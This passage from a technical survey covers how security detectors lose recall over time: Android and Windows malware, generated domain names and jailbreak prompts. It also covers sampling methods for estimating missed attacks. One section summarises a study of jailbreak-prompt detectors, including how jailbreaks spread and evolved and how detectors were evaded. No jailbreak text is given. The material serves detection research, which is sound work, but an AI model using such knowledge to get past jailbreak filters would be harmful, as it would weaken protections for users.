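The computing time is usually manageable. With five years of data, a twelve-month training window and monthly steps, the researcher trains 48 models and obtains 1,176 combinations of model and test month. Chow and colleagues needed about two minutes to train Drebin on a year of apps, so 48 models would take under two hours. HCC, the slowest of their five detectors to train, took about 24 minutes, so 48 models would take about 19 hours. These times exclude feature extraction, which is slow but only has to be done once per app.

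### Old and fresh models on the same month

The results of a rolling evaluation fit in a matrix with one row for each training date and one column for each test month. The invented example below shows recall at a fixed false positive rate for four models.

| Training data end in | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90% | 86% | 70% | 78% |
| February | | 90% | 74% | 82% |
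| March | | | 78% | 86% |
| April | | | | 90% |

Each row is the decay curve of a frozen model. The January model loses 16 points between March and April, but the April column suggests that April was a hard month for every model. Even the March model, with training data only a month old, scored 78% in April, compared with 90% for other fresh models. A team that had only the January row might think that its model had suddenly gone stale. Of the 20 points that the January model lost between February and April, 12 also show up in a fresh model, and the other eight are due to the model's age.

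The diagonal, where every model is one month old, shows how well a team would do if it retrained every month. Labels often arrive too late for a team to train on last month's data, so a fair comparison should withhold any label that wasn't available on the training date.

There is a limit to how far this separation can go. Let c be the date when a model's training data end, t the test date and a the model's age. Suppose recall changes in a straight line with each of them:

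recall = μ + αa + βt + γc.

Age is the test date minus the training date, so a − t + c = 0 in every cell of the matrix. An analyst can therefore add any number k to α, subtract it from β and add it to γ without changing any predicted value. Demographers have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth.

Apart from the dip in April, the simplest explanation of the example is that models lose four points for every month of age. The results fit equally well if models don't age at all, but each month is four points harder than the last for every model, and each model is four points better than the one trained a month earlier. Both explanations predict 78% for the January model in May and 90% for the April model. More data of the same kind won't decide between them, because a model's age always equals the test month minus the training month.

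The April dip departs from a straight line, so no combination of steady trends can produce it. To separate the trends themselves, the analyst usually assumes that the training date has no effect of its own (γ = 0), which fixes the other two trends. This assumption is fairly reasonable when every model trains on the same amount of data from the same sources, but much less so with an expanding window, where later models have more data.

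A team can decide whether to retrain without the full decomposition. In May, replacing the January model with the April model would raise recall by 12 points under either explanation.

The matrix also doesn't show why attackers changed their apps. A fresh model trained on rewritten apps would outperform the January model whether attackers had rewritten them to evade it or to suit a new version of Android. If all models do badly in a given month, the cause could be a new malware family or attackers who had found a weakness in the features the models share. Archive studies such as TESSERACT avoid this problem because they test models that nobody had deployed. With a deployed detector, attacker adaptation and other change may both reduce recall, and the matrix shows only their combined effect.

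### How much a monthly figure can wobble

Shorter test periods show more precisely when recall fell, but each one contains fewer attacks. If a period has n independent malicious inputs and recall is r, the standard error of the measured recall is √[r(1 − r)/n]. Kan and colleagues' data contain 26,387 malicious apps over 60 months, or about 440 a month. At 50% recall, the 95% confidence interval for a month is about 5 points either way. Weekly periods would have about 100 malicious apps each, and the interval would be about 10 points either way.

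Some months have much less data than others. Transcendent contains only 75 samples for December 2016, according to Chow and colleagues. If a tenth of them were malware, recall for that month would be calculated from only seven or eight apps, yet AUT weights every month equally. When Chow and colleagues left out December 2016, HCC's average yearly AUT rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

The formula is also valid only if attacks are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 440 malicious apps in a month belong to 40 families of equal size, and the detector either catches a whole family or misses it. The month then has only 40 independent results, and the interval widens from 5 points to about 15. A better method is to resample whole families or campaigns many times, recalculate recall each time and measure how much it varies.

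Comparisons between two models are more precise than this suggests, because both models score the same apps. Suppose the fresh model catches 40 apps that the old one misses, and the old one catches 10 that the fresh one misses. The fresh model's recall is then higher by 30 out of 440, or 6.8 points. The margin of error would be about 6.6 points if the two recalls were treated as separate measurements, but it is about 3.1 points using only the apps on which the models disagree, so the difference is much more convincing. Resampling families also works for this comparison.

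The scores for different splits are not independent, because their test periods may overlap and successive models may share training data. A standard deviation over four splits describes how much results vary from year to year, but it shouldn't be read as a confidence interval.

Near-duplicate apps can also distort the recall curve. A date boundary keeps future apps out of the training data, but a campaign active in both December and January puts almost identical apps on both sides of it. The model catches these easily in January, so recall starts too high and then drops when the campaign ends. The curve therefore exaggerates how quickly the model lost the ability to recognise new malware.

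Removing duplicates isn't always right, though. If attackers sent the same app ten thousand times, a deployed detector had to stop every copy. Recall with duplicates measures how much malicious traffic the detector catches, while recall without them comes closer to measuring how many different attacks it recognises. The choice can also affect which model looks best. *R+R* (2024), a replication study of Android malware detectors, found that well-tuned tree-based models consistently beat more complex neural networks, especially after duplicates were removed. Researchers should report both figures where they can.

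### Which date belongs to an app?

Everything so far assumes the dates are right, but an Android app can have at least three. Its code file may contain a last-modified date, the store has the upload date, and archives such as AndroZoo and VirusTotal record when they first received the app.

The date in the code file is the least trustworthy. Attackers can easily change it, and Chow and colleagues note that Android's development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. It is also misleading for malware that is released again, because an app built in 2014 and re-released in 2018 counts as a 2014 app, although defenders had to deal with it in 2018.

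Chow and colleagues demonstrated the effect by using the same rules to draw two sets of samples for the years 2014 to 2018, one from AndroZoo as it stood in May 2025 and the other from a reconstruction of its 2019 contents. More of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in the training year in the 2025 set than in the 2019 set, because the archive had continued to receive old malware after 2019. The drift that a researcher measures for a fixed period can therefore depend on when the researcher collects the data.

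Archive dates may also fail to match when an app reached the store. Chow and colleagues compared them with upload dates for about 430,000 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. AndroZoo's dates agreed with the store's better than VirusTotal's did, but neither was reliable. For malware from 2023, VirusTotal's dates fitted the store's timeline no better than random dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend using upload dates when the aim is to represent what a store received.

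Errors in app dates can bias a decay curve as well as add noise to it. If an app's recorded date is too early, the app may end up in the training data when it belongs in the test data, and the researcher unknowingly trains the model on an app from the test period. If the recorded date is too late, an old app that resembles the training data appears in a late test month and makes the model seem to decay less than it does.

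### Two datasets for the same years

Chow and colleagues tested whether two datasets from the same years give similar results when the training data comes first, the dates match and the malware share is realistic. They used Transcendent and APIGraph, which both cover 2014 to 2018 and meet all three conditions. The table gives each detector's mean AUT for F1 over the four yearly splits, with the standard deviation in brackets.

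| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.72 (0.06) |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 (0.03) | 0.70 (0.10) |
| MalScan | 0.72 (0.09) | 0.56 (0.16) |
| RAMDA | 0.73 (0.09) | 0.57 (0.11) |
| HCC | 0.91 (0.01) | 0.72 (0.06) |

Every detector scored 16 to 20 points higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent. The malware in the two datasets also changed differently. Chow and colleagues trained on 2014 data and calculated the share of each later month's malware that came from families already present in 2014. In Transcendent the share declined steadily as new families replaced old ones, while in APIGraph it had no clear trend. Someone using only APIGraph could conclude that Android malware had barely changed in four years.

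APIGraph counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, whereas Transcendent required four. Apps that 15 engines flag are probably easier for any detector to catch. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a minimum of two engines, HCC's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77 over the full test period and from 0.84 to 0.68 over the last 18 months. The strict rule had hidden much of the later decay. But 0.77 is still far above HCC's score on Transcendent, so the labelling rule can't explain the whole difference.

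The source of the apps probably matters too. Nearly all the benign apps in APIGraph were available on Google Play, while 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a collection of malicious files. A detector can therefore separate the two classes by learning what Google Play apps look like. In a separate experiment without a time split, Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other stores. Its F1 was 0.90 on test data with the same arrangement, compared with 0.78 when both classes came from Google Play. Drebin had mostly learned to recognise the store, so its F1 was only 0.08 when the test malware came from Google Play and the benign apps came from elsewhere.

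Such a shortcut could also flatten a decay curve. Differences between stores may last for years while malware families come and go, so a detector that relies on those differences would seem to age slowly until it had to classify malware from Google Play.

Chow and colleagues followed their own recommendations when they built the 2021–2023 sample. All the apps came from Google Play and were dated by upload, malware needed at least two antivirus detections, and 10% of the apps were malware. HCC had the best average score on this sample, at 0.46, compared with its 0.91 on APIGraph. The comparison is loose because the years are different, but a gap this large is a good reason to be sceptical of slow decay in a dataset whose malware and benign apps come from different sources.

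## How fast do detectors decay?

Measured rates of decay vary widely. Android malware detectors trained on apps from 2013 lost more than half of their F1 score within four years, while a detector of machine-generated domain names lost less than three points of recall in five years. Part of this difference comes from the tests. Chow and colleagues found that two collections of Android apps from the same years can give scores 16 to 20 points apart.

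### Android malware

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) follow frozen models for longer than most studies do. They gathered 858,859 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 because the archive had too few usable entries from that year. They labelled the apps by the same antivirus rule as Kan and colleagues, then trained models on the 2013 apps alone and tested them on apps from later years.

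They also described each app with three types of features. Static features come from the app's files, such as the permissions it requests. Dynamic features record what it does in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Graph features summarise which of its functions call which. LAMDA, a slightly larger benchmark that Haque and colleagues published in 2026, covers 1,008,381 apps over 12 years but consists mainly of static features, so researchers can't use it to test whether detectors based on dynamic features age differently.

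With static features, LightGBM, a decision-tree model, had an F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014. Its F1 averaged 0.40 for 2016–2017 and 0.36 for 2018–2025. A linear model's F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.44 and then 0.33 over the same periods. Most of the loss had happened by the third or fourth year. F1 also varied widely around these averages. LightGBM's standard deviation for 2016–2017 was 0.32, so it almost certainly did tolerably in one of those years and very badly in the other.

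LightGBM's ROC-AUC fell much less than its F1, from 0.98 in 2014 to 0.82 in 2016–2017 and 0.84 after that. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious app scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance. The old model still ranked apps far better than chance, so some of the lost F1 probably reflects a threshold that no longer suited the scores, or a change in malware's share of the test data. A team could recover some of that loss by resetting the threshold, but an AUC of 0.84 is far below what a detector needs if it is allowed only one false alarm per thousand benign apps.

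F1 and AUC don't separate missed malware from false alarms, and false alarms may explain part of the decline. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's features with those of 2013 and found that benign apps had changed more than malware, especially in their graph features. Benign change can lower F1 without affecting recall, so we can't attribute the whole fall in F1 from 0.92 to 0.36 to lost recall.

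*Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall separately for several existing detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested on apps from 2017 to 2021. About half of the test apps were malware. MaMaDroid had a precision of 87% and a recall of 67%. CL-Malware, which was designed for continual updating, had a precision of 84% and a recall of 86%. The two raise false alarms at broadly similar rates, but MaMaDroid misses more than twice as much malware. At the 10% malware share that Kan and colleagues consider realistic, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 43% for MaMaDroid and 37% for CL-Malware. These figures don't show how fast the detectors decay, because there is no matching test on apps from the training years.

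The speed of decay also depends on which year the training data comes from. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* uses KronoDroid, a collection of apps from 2008 to 2020, and trains seven kinds of classifier on apps from single years. Accuracy and F1 fall as the gap between training and test years grows, but models trained on 2008–2011 lose considerably more than those trained on 2012–2015. Android was young in the earlier period, and its apps may have been changing faster.

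Retraining on all past years raised the later scores, but not to the level of same-year tests. Some of the remaining gap may not be decay. The same-year tests hold out random apps from the training year, so their scores are probably too high for the same reason as cross-validation scores.

Fresh labels slow the decay considerably. Kamol and colleagues tested a method from Chen and colleagues that selects up to 400 apps a month for labelling and then retrains. With static features, it scored 96 out of 100 for 2014, 87 for 2016–2017 and 71 for 2018–2025. It did far better than any frozen model but still lost 25 points. Another adaptation method, CADE, scored only 21 in the last period, below most of the frozen models that used the same features.

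### Windows malware

Decay looks much slower in a recent test on Windows programs. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) used 24,120 benign and 16,694 malicious programs, and divided the test programs into four equal-sized groups by the date they were first seen. The first three groups cover four months each and the last covers seven.

| Test programs first seen | EMBER | ResNeXt+ | AsmRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | 0.948 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
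| October 2023 to January 2024 | 0.936 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| February to May 2024 | 0.922 | 0.913 | 0.957 |
| June to December 2024 | 0.905 | 0.898 | 0.951 |

The figures are F1 scores. EMBER uses statistics about the whole file, ResNeXt+ treats the file's bytes as an image, and AsmRAG compares a program's individual functions with those of known malware. EMBER lost 4.3 points in a little over a year and AsmRAG lost 1.7.

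These losses are probably smaller than a deployed detector's would be. The malware belongs to only 17 families, and almost exactly a fifth of each family is in the test set (334 of 1,671 samples for the largest, 92 of 459 for one of the smaller ones). A single cut-off date would be very unlikely to produce such even shares, so Karbab probably split the samples within each family. If so, the detectors had already trained on every family in the test, and the scores measure how detectors age on new samples of known families but not the effect of new families.

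### Machine-generated domain names

Malware on an infected computer has to find the server that controls it. A fixed address is easy to block, so some malware families generate many domain names from a formula and try them until one works. Defenders can try to recognise these names from their spelling alone.

In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) tested how long that ability lasts. They took benign names from lists of the most popular websites and malicious ones from DGArchive, whose curators reverse-engineer the formulas and list every name each one generates. They trained their own model, DRIFT, and about ten others on names from 2017 to 2019, then tested each frozen model on names from every year from 2020 to 2025. The table compares DRIFT with MIT, a neural network from 2016.

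| Test year | DRIFT: false negative rate | DRIFT: false positive rate | MIT: false negative rate | MIT: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 2021 | 4.5% | 3.1% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| 2022 | 4.5% | 3.4% | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 4.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| 2024 | 6.6% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| 2025 | 6.7% | 9.7% | 10.6% | 7.1% |

DRIFT's recall fell from 96.0% to 93.3%, but this drop understates the decay because its false positive rate nearly tripled. Keeping that rate at its 2020 level would have required a stricter threshold in 2025, which would have lowered recall further.

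Precision falls much more than recall. If 1% of the names on a network were malicious, DRIFT's precision would drop from about 23% in 2020 to 9% in 2025, almost entirely because of extra false alarms.

The sudden jump in 2024 may partly reflect changes in the test set. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise in false positives to new fashions in naming legitimate sites, but those would probably have shown up more gradually. Their data changed at about the same time. One of the two popularity lists ended in 2022, and the number of benign entries they collected fell from about 15.6 million for 2022 to 1.9 million for 2024. The number of malicious families in the collection rose from 81 to 148 in 2024.

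The averages also give more weight to families that generate more names. In a breakdown by family, DRIFT caught 94% of names overall, but its average recall across families was 67%. Recall would be much lower on a network whose infections came from families that generate fewer names.

One model in the comparison, a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3, barely decayed. It missed about 19% of malicious names in every test year and wrongly flagged about 20% of benign ones. But every other model had lower error rates of both kinds, even in 2025.

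### Jailbreak prompts

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured decay in a detector of jailbreak prompts. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from late February to late December 2023. They restricted the jailbreaks to general-purpose ones, which people can combine with almost any harmful request, and left out attacks that unfold over several messages.

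Chatbot companies keep their users' traffic private, so Piet and colleagues approximated it. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from dated posts on Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing sites. These posts were in an existing labelled dataset, but the labels were poor, and only about a third of its 2,674 distinct entries were general-purpose jailbreaks.

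The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked, and archived copies record the votes for 76 suitable jailbreaks. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks at random. Roughly half the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. Each jailbreak then received a different harmful request. Much of the drift in this dataset is therefore composition change, as fixed texts become more or less popular, and the arrival of new texts.

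They trained a small language model on the first month of labelled data and froze it. Over the next nine months, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Recall therefore fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, and more than 25 times as many jailbreaks got through.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The dataset has roughly 390 jailbreaks a month, so a 5.5% miss rate is about 20 missed prompts. Since most of the jailbreaks reuse 76 texts, the misses may come from only a few texts.

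#### Retraining without new labels

Piet and colleagues then tried retraining the detector on its own verdicts. At the end of each week, the current model labelled that week's prompts, and they retrained it on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. For comparison, they also retrained it with correct human labels for every prompt, which would be far too expensive in practice. The table gives recall over the whole test period, so the frozen model's miss rate is about 4% here rather than the 5.5% for the last month.

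| Labelled data at the start | Updating | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.1% | 95.8% |
| One month | Weekly, human labels | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| One week | None | 0.3% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, human labels | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 0.3% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 0.3% | 95.6% |
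| One week | Every two months, own labels | 0.3% | 95.5% |

After an initial month of labelled data, training the model on its own labels worked as well as training it on human ones and cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's model still detected nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks, including ones with some unfamiliar wording, and it learned the new wording by training on them before the jailbreaks changed again.

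Self-training can also reinforce mistakes, because a jailbreak that the model misses goes into the training data as a benign example. A model that started with only a week of labelled data made more of these mistakes, and retraining it every two months on its own labels was no better than leaving it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 1%, retraining it weekly on its own labels gave a recall of 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for the frozen model. However, Piet and colleagues ran most of these variations only once, and the frozen model's recall in the main experiment had a confidence interval of plus or minus two points, so the half-point difference may be noise.

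Self-training also works only if new attacks somewhat resemble old ones. When Piet and colleagues tested the updated detector on prompts from two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset, it caught only 9% of one kind and 12% of the other. If either method had become popular, recall would have fallen sharply at once, and the detector would have labelled most of the new attacks as benign training examples.

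The dataset may also make detection look easier than it is. Nearly all the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, while the benign prompts come from a chatbot's log. A detector could learn some of the differences between these sources, as Drebin learned to recognise app stores. The prompts also date from 2023, and the chatbots the jailbreaks targeted have changed a great deal since.

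### The figures together

| Detector and study | Inputs | Training data | Tests compared | Measure | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, Kamol and colleagues | Android apps | 2013 | 2014 and 2018–2025 | F1 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| EMBER, Karbab | Windows programs | Other samples of the same 17 families | Mid-2023 and late 2024 | F1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| AsmRAG, Karbab | Windows programs | Other samples of the same 17 families | Mid-2023 and late 2024 | F1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
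| MIT, Lee and colleagues | Domain names | 2017–2019 | 2020 and 2025 | Recall, same threshold | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, Lee and colleagues | Domain names | 2017–2019 | 2020 and 2025 | Recall, same threshold | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Frozen detector, Piet and colleagues | Jailbreak prompts | One month of 2023 | First and ninth months after training | Recall at 0.1% false positives | 99.8% | 94.5% |

Only the domain-name and jailbreak figures measure recall. DRIFT's recall fell by about half a percentage point a year, while the jailbreak detector's fell at a rate of about seven points a year. But the jailbreak detector's recall started so high that after nine months it still caught a larger share of attacks than DRIFT did in 2025, with a far lower false positive rate.

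These rates are risky to extrapolate because the decay isn't linear. The Android models lost most of their F1 in the first few years and comparatively little in the next eight. DRIFT's recall barely changed between 2021 and 2023, then dropped two points in a year.

### Why the rates differ

A detector loses recall slowly if old attacks stay in circulation. A domain-generating formula keeps producing similar names for years, and changing it means updating the malware on infected machines. The domain-name data gained 67 new families in 2024, but the yearly count of malicious names rose only from about 19.8 million to 20.8 million, so most of the names in the test probably still came from older formulas. Jailbreaks are much easier to replace, since anyone can copy a new one from a website.

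The choice of features also matters, even on identical data. On apps from 2018 to 2025, LightGBM had an F1 of 0.36 with static features, 0.30 with graph features and 0.25 with dynamic features. The best combination of these features reached 0.48. Kamol and colleagues built the static feature list from 2013 apps, so the static model could not represent system functions introduced after that year.

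Karbab showed how fragile surface features can be by compiling the same malware source code with different settings, which changes the file a great deal but not the program's behaviour. Depending on the settings, EMBER's F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.93, while AsmRAG's stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. A detector like EMBER can therefore lose recall when programmers change their tools for any reason.

Features closer to what makes an input harmful tend to last longer. Piet and colleagues built a second jailbreak detector that tests what a prompt does. If a prompt has drawn a harmful answer from a chatbot, the detector puts other harmful requests into the same jailbreak and checks whether the chatbot answers those too. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months. It also caught 40% of one automated attack and 59% of another, both of which the self-trained detector mostly missed. However, it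 was less accurate on ordinary jailbreaks, catching 81.5% of all attempts at a 1% false positive rate, and it has to run a chatbot several times for each suspicious prompt.

Dataset construction can hide or exaggerate all of these effects. Kamol and colleagues kept only apps for which all three kinds of analysis succeeded, which cut the dataset from about 1.5 million apps to 858,859. If apps that are hard to analyse are also hard to detect, leaving them out raised the scores, and it also altered the curve if their number varied from year to year.

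Attackers' access to feedback may also help explain why jailbreaks changed faster than domain names. A chatbot user knows within seconds whether a jailbreak has worked, and votes on JailbreakChat let others see which ones did. A botnet operator whose malware still connects through one of its generated names may have no reason to change anything. None of these studies varied what attackers could observe, so this explanation is a conjecture.

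### What the decay says about attackers

Like TESSERACT, these studies all tested models that had not been deployed, so all the loss they measured was independent loss. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume in their threat model that attackers are unaware of the detector or don't try to evade it.

The attackers may still have been reacting to other defences. As companies trained their chatbots to refuse known jailbreaks, users moved on to new ones. Lee and colleagues describe botnet authors as changing their formulas to evade filters. The studies don't estimate how much of the decay these reactions caused.

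Change that attackers didn't cause may also make their later adaptation more damaging. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* tests this by altering the recorded features of malicious and benign apps to mislead Android detectors, separately from the data's natural drift. With static features, the main type of alteration reversed about a fifth of correct verdicts. As the gap between training and test years grew, accuracy on the altered apps also fell further below its level when both years were the same (correlations of 0.56 to 0.76).

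Part of that fall is ordinary decay, because older models also misclassify more unaltered apps. For some combinations of features and training years, though, accuracy fell faster on altered apps than on unaltered ones. The alterations changed lists of features, and a working app might not be able to have the altered features, so the results are weak evidence about what real attackers could achieve. They do suggest that the same evasive effort may reduce an old model's recall more than a new one's.

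## How can recall be estimated when missed attacks are not labelled?

Unlike a researcher with a labelled archive, a team with a live detector has labels mostly for the inputs that the detector flagged, so few of the attacks it missed are labelled.

For example, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system like the one their industrial partner runs. Each day a model ranks the authorised card payments by risk, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the few riskiest ones. These calls produce reliable labels quickly. For the other payments, the bank waits for cardholders to dispute charges they don't recognise. After a set period, such as a month, it treats every undisputed payment as genuine. If the model misses a fraud and the cardholder doesn't notice it, the bank records the payment as genuine and trains the next model on that label.

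When investigators find a compromised card, they also check its other recent payments, which reveals some frauds that the model passed. But these frauds all come from cards already known to be compromised, so they are a poor guide to the missed frauds on other cards.

The system also has fixed rules that deny some payments outright. Nobody disputes a payment that never went through, so the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. This is less of a problem for a mail filter, because the team can keep a blocked message and have someone read it later.

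### Auditing the unflagged inputs

The most direct solution is an audit sample. A team draws flagged and unflagged inputs with known probabilities, and reviewers label them. A modest random sample of alerts gives a good estimate of precision, but estimating the number of missed attacks is much harder because they are rare among unflagged inputs.

Suppose a detector has 9,000 confirmed catches in a month and misses another 1,000 attacks among a million unflagged inputs. Its recall is 90%, but the team doesn't know that. If reviewers label 10,000 unflagged inputs chosen at random, they will find about 10 misses. Each sampled input represents 100 unflagged ones, so the team estimates 1,000 misses. But a count of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18, which scales to between 480 and 1,840 misses in the full million, so recall could be from 83% to 95%.

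In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) set a stricter target: estimating the share of misses to within 20% of its true value with 95% probability. With simple random sampling, the team in the example would have to review about 96,000 inputs to meet it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue for reporting precision and recall, because plain accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) hides misses. In their simulation, a simple keyword filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

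To reduce the labelling effort, they recommend stratified sampling, in which the team groups the unflagged inputs by score and samples each group separately. Suppose the top-scoring 5% of unflagged inputs (50,000) contain 800 of the missed attacks, and the other 950,000 contain 200. If reviewers label 5,000 inputs from each group, they will find about 80 misses in the higher-scoring group, each representing 10 inputs, and about one in the lower-scoring group, representing 190.

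Let part h contain Nₕ inputs, of which reviewers label nₕ and find xₕ misses. The estimated number of misses is

M = Σ Nₕ xₕ / nₕ,

and with C confirmed catches, estimated recall is C / (C + M). The standard error of M is

√[ Σ Nₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ ],

where pₕ is the share of misses in part h, which the analyst estimates as xₕ/nₕ. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) combines the variances of separate parts in the same way when estimating a classifier's accuracy.

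In the example, the standard error is 214 misses, compared with 316 for the uniform sample. A uniform sample would need more than twice as many reviews to be as precise. In a simulation by Wei and colleagues, the best design likewise needed about half as many labels as random sampling. The gain was larger in a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), where drawing 60 items from each of ten strata cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

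The same idea works without separate parts. If input i had probability qᵢ of entering the sample and reviewers find that it is a miss, it counts as 1/qᵢ misses. Dobi and colleagues sample content at Pinterest in roughly this way. They use a risk score to make some items more likely to enter the sample, but never as a label, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

Recall is a ratio, and *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that an estimate of a ratio is biased even when the counts in it are not. In this example the bias is less than 0.1 percentage points, so the team can ignore it.

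### When misses move to low scores

The lower part contains only a fifth of the misses but contributes 83% of the variance. Misses will also move there if attackers adapt, because an attacker who learns what the detector looks for will produce inputs with lower scores. The table shows the standard error for three ways to allocate 10,000 reviews, first with the original 800 misses in the upper part and 200 in the lower, then with these numbers swapped.

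| Reviews | 800 upper, 200 lower | 200 upper, 800 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 316 | 316 |
| 5,000 in each part | 214 | 392 |
| 2,500 upper, 7,500 lower | 203 | 324 |

If reviews are split equally between the two parts, the audit becomes less precise than simple random sampling once the misses have moved. Assigning three-quarters of the reviews to the lower part is better than an equal split, whether or not the misses have moved. The upper part needs fewer reviews, even though reviewers would find the most misses there, because the team can already estimate it well.

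The lower part can also make an audit look more precise than it is. In the original case, there is a 35% chance that 5,000 reviews of the lower part will find no misses. The team would then estimate about 800 misses in total, with a standard error of only 89, because the formula assigns no uncertainty to a part with no observed misses. But finding none in 5,000 reviews is compatible with as many as 570 misses in that part. With counts this small, the team should use an exact interval instead of the formula.

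Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from each part of the inputs, then assign the remaining reviews according to how much the labels in each part vary. Before calculating this variation, they add one imaginary miss and one imaginary non-miss to each part, so that a part with no misses in the pilot still gets some of the remaining reviews. They found that larger pilots helped when misses were rare, but dividing the inputs into more parts did not.

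Another option is to sort the unflagged inputs with a second model whose verdicts attackers never see. An attack reworked to get past the deployed detector may still score high on a model that uses different features, in which case the misses will again be concentrated in a small part of the data. Otherwise, the audit will be less precise but still unbiased.

Reviewers' mistakes distort this estimate, as they do Pinterest's prevalence figures, and a larger sample doesn't correct for them. If reviewers wrongly call one benign input in a thousand malicious, estimated recall will fall from 90% to 82%. Most of these errors will be in the lower part, where reviewers would find about five false misses for every real one. The team should therefore have a second person check each apparent miss there, which takes little work because there are so few.

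An audit also needs its own random sample, because the reviews that improve a detector most are often useless for estimating recall. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) simulated experts who labelled an average of 80 programs a day for a detector retrained weekly. Its recall rose from 72% to 89% at a 0.5% false positive rate. The experts labelled the most suspicious programs that antivirus products and the current model had not already marked as malicious. Low-scoring programs could not be selected, so weighting the labelled programs could not reveal how much malware was among the low-scoring ones.

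### Comparing two months

Suppose the team repeats the audit later, with 5,000 reviews in each part. The detector now has 8,000 confirmed catches, and the audit estimates 2,000 misses, 1,200 in the upper part and 800 in the lower.

The analyst multiplies the standard error of the number of misses, M, by C / (C + M)² to get the standard error of recall, where C is the number of catches. If C is treated as known, the result is 1.9 percentage points for the first month and 3.2 for the second. If C is also an estimate, Wei and colleagues suggest resampling the labels many times and repeating the whole calculation each time.

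| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed catches | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Estimated misses | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Estimated recall | 90% | 80% |
| 95% interval | 86.2% to 93.8% | 73.7% to 86.3% |

To judge whether the change could be chance, the analyst should calculate an interval for the difference itself, even though the two separate intervals overlap slightly. The standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 3.2²), or about 3.8 points, so the fall is 10 points with an interval of 2.6 to 17.4. Recall probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. Two audits of this size would usually fail to detect a fall of five points.

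Averaging several months on each side of the comparison makes the estimate more precise but makes a sudden drop harder to date. The interval reflects only chance in which inputs went to reviewers. If one large campaign got through in the later month, recall really was low that month, but it may recover when the campaign ends.

### Using a second detector

Capture–recapture can estimate misses with far fewer reviews. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch already have marks. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses a version with two inspectors who check the same products. It needs three counts: the defects that only the first inspector found (a), those that only the second found (b), and those that both found (m). If the inspectors' chances of finding a defect are independent, the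 number that both missed is about

a × b / m.

Two detectors can take the place of the inspectors if both score every input and reviewers confirm which flagged inputs are attacks. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks. The first detector catches 9,000 and the second catches 6,000, including 5,400 that the first also caught. Then a is 3,600, b is 600 and m is 5,400, so both detectors missed an estimated 400 attacks. Adding the 600 that only the second detector caught gives an estimated 1,000 misses for the first detector and a recall of 90%.

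The calculation uses the second detector's catches as a sample of all attacks. The first detector caught 5,400 of those 6,000, or 90%, and the method assumes that it caught the same share of the attacks the second one missed.

That assumption usually fails because some attacks are harder for any detector to catch. Suppose 8,000 attacks are easy and 2,000 are hard. The first detector catches 97.5% of the easy attacks and 60% of the hard ones, while the second catches 70% of the easy attacks and 20% of the hard ones. Even if the detectors are independent within each group, both tend to miss the same hard attacks. In the last column below, attackers have changed the hard attacks so that neither detector catches any of them.

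| | Independent detectors | Some attacks harder | Hard attacks escape both |
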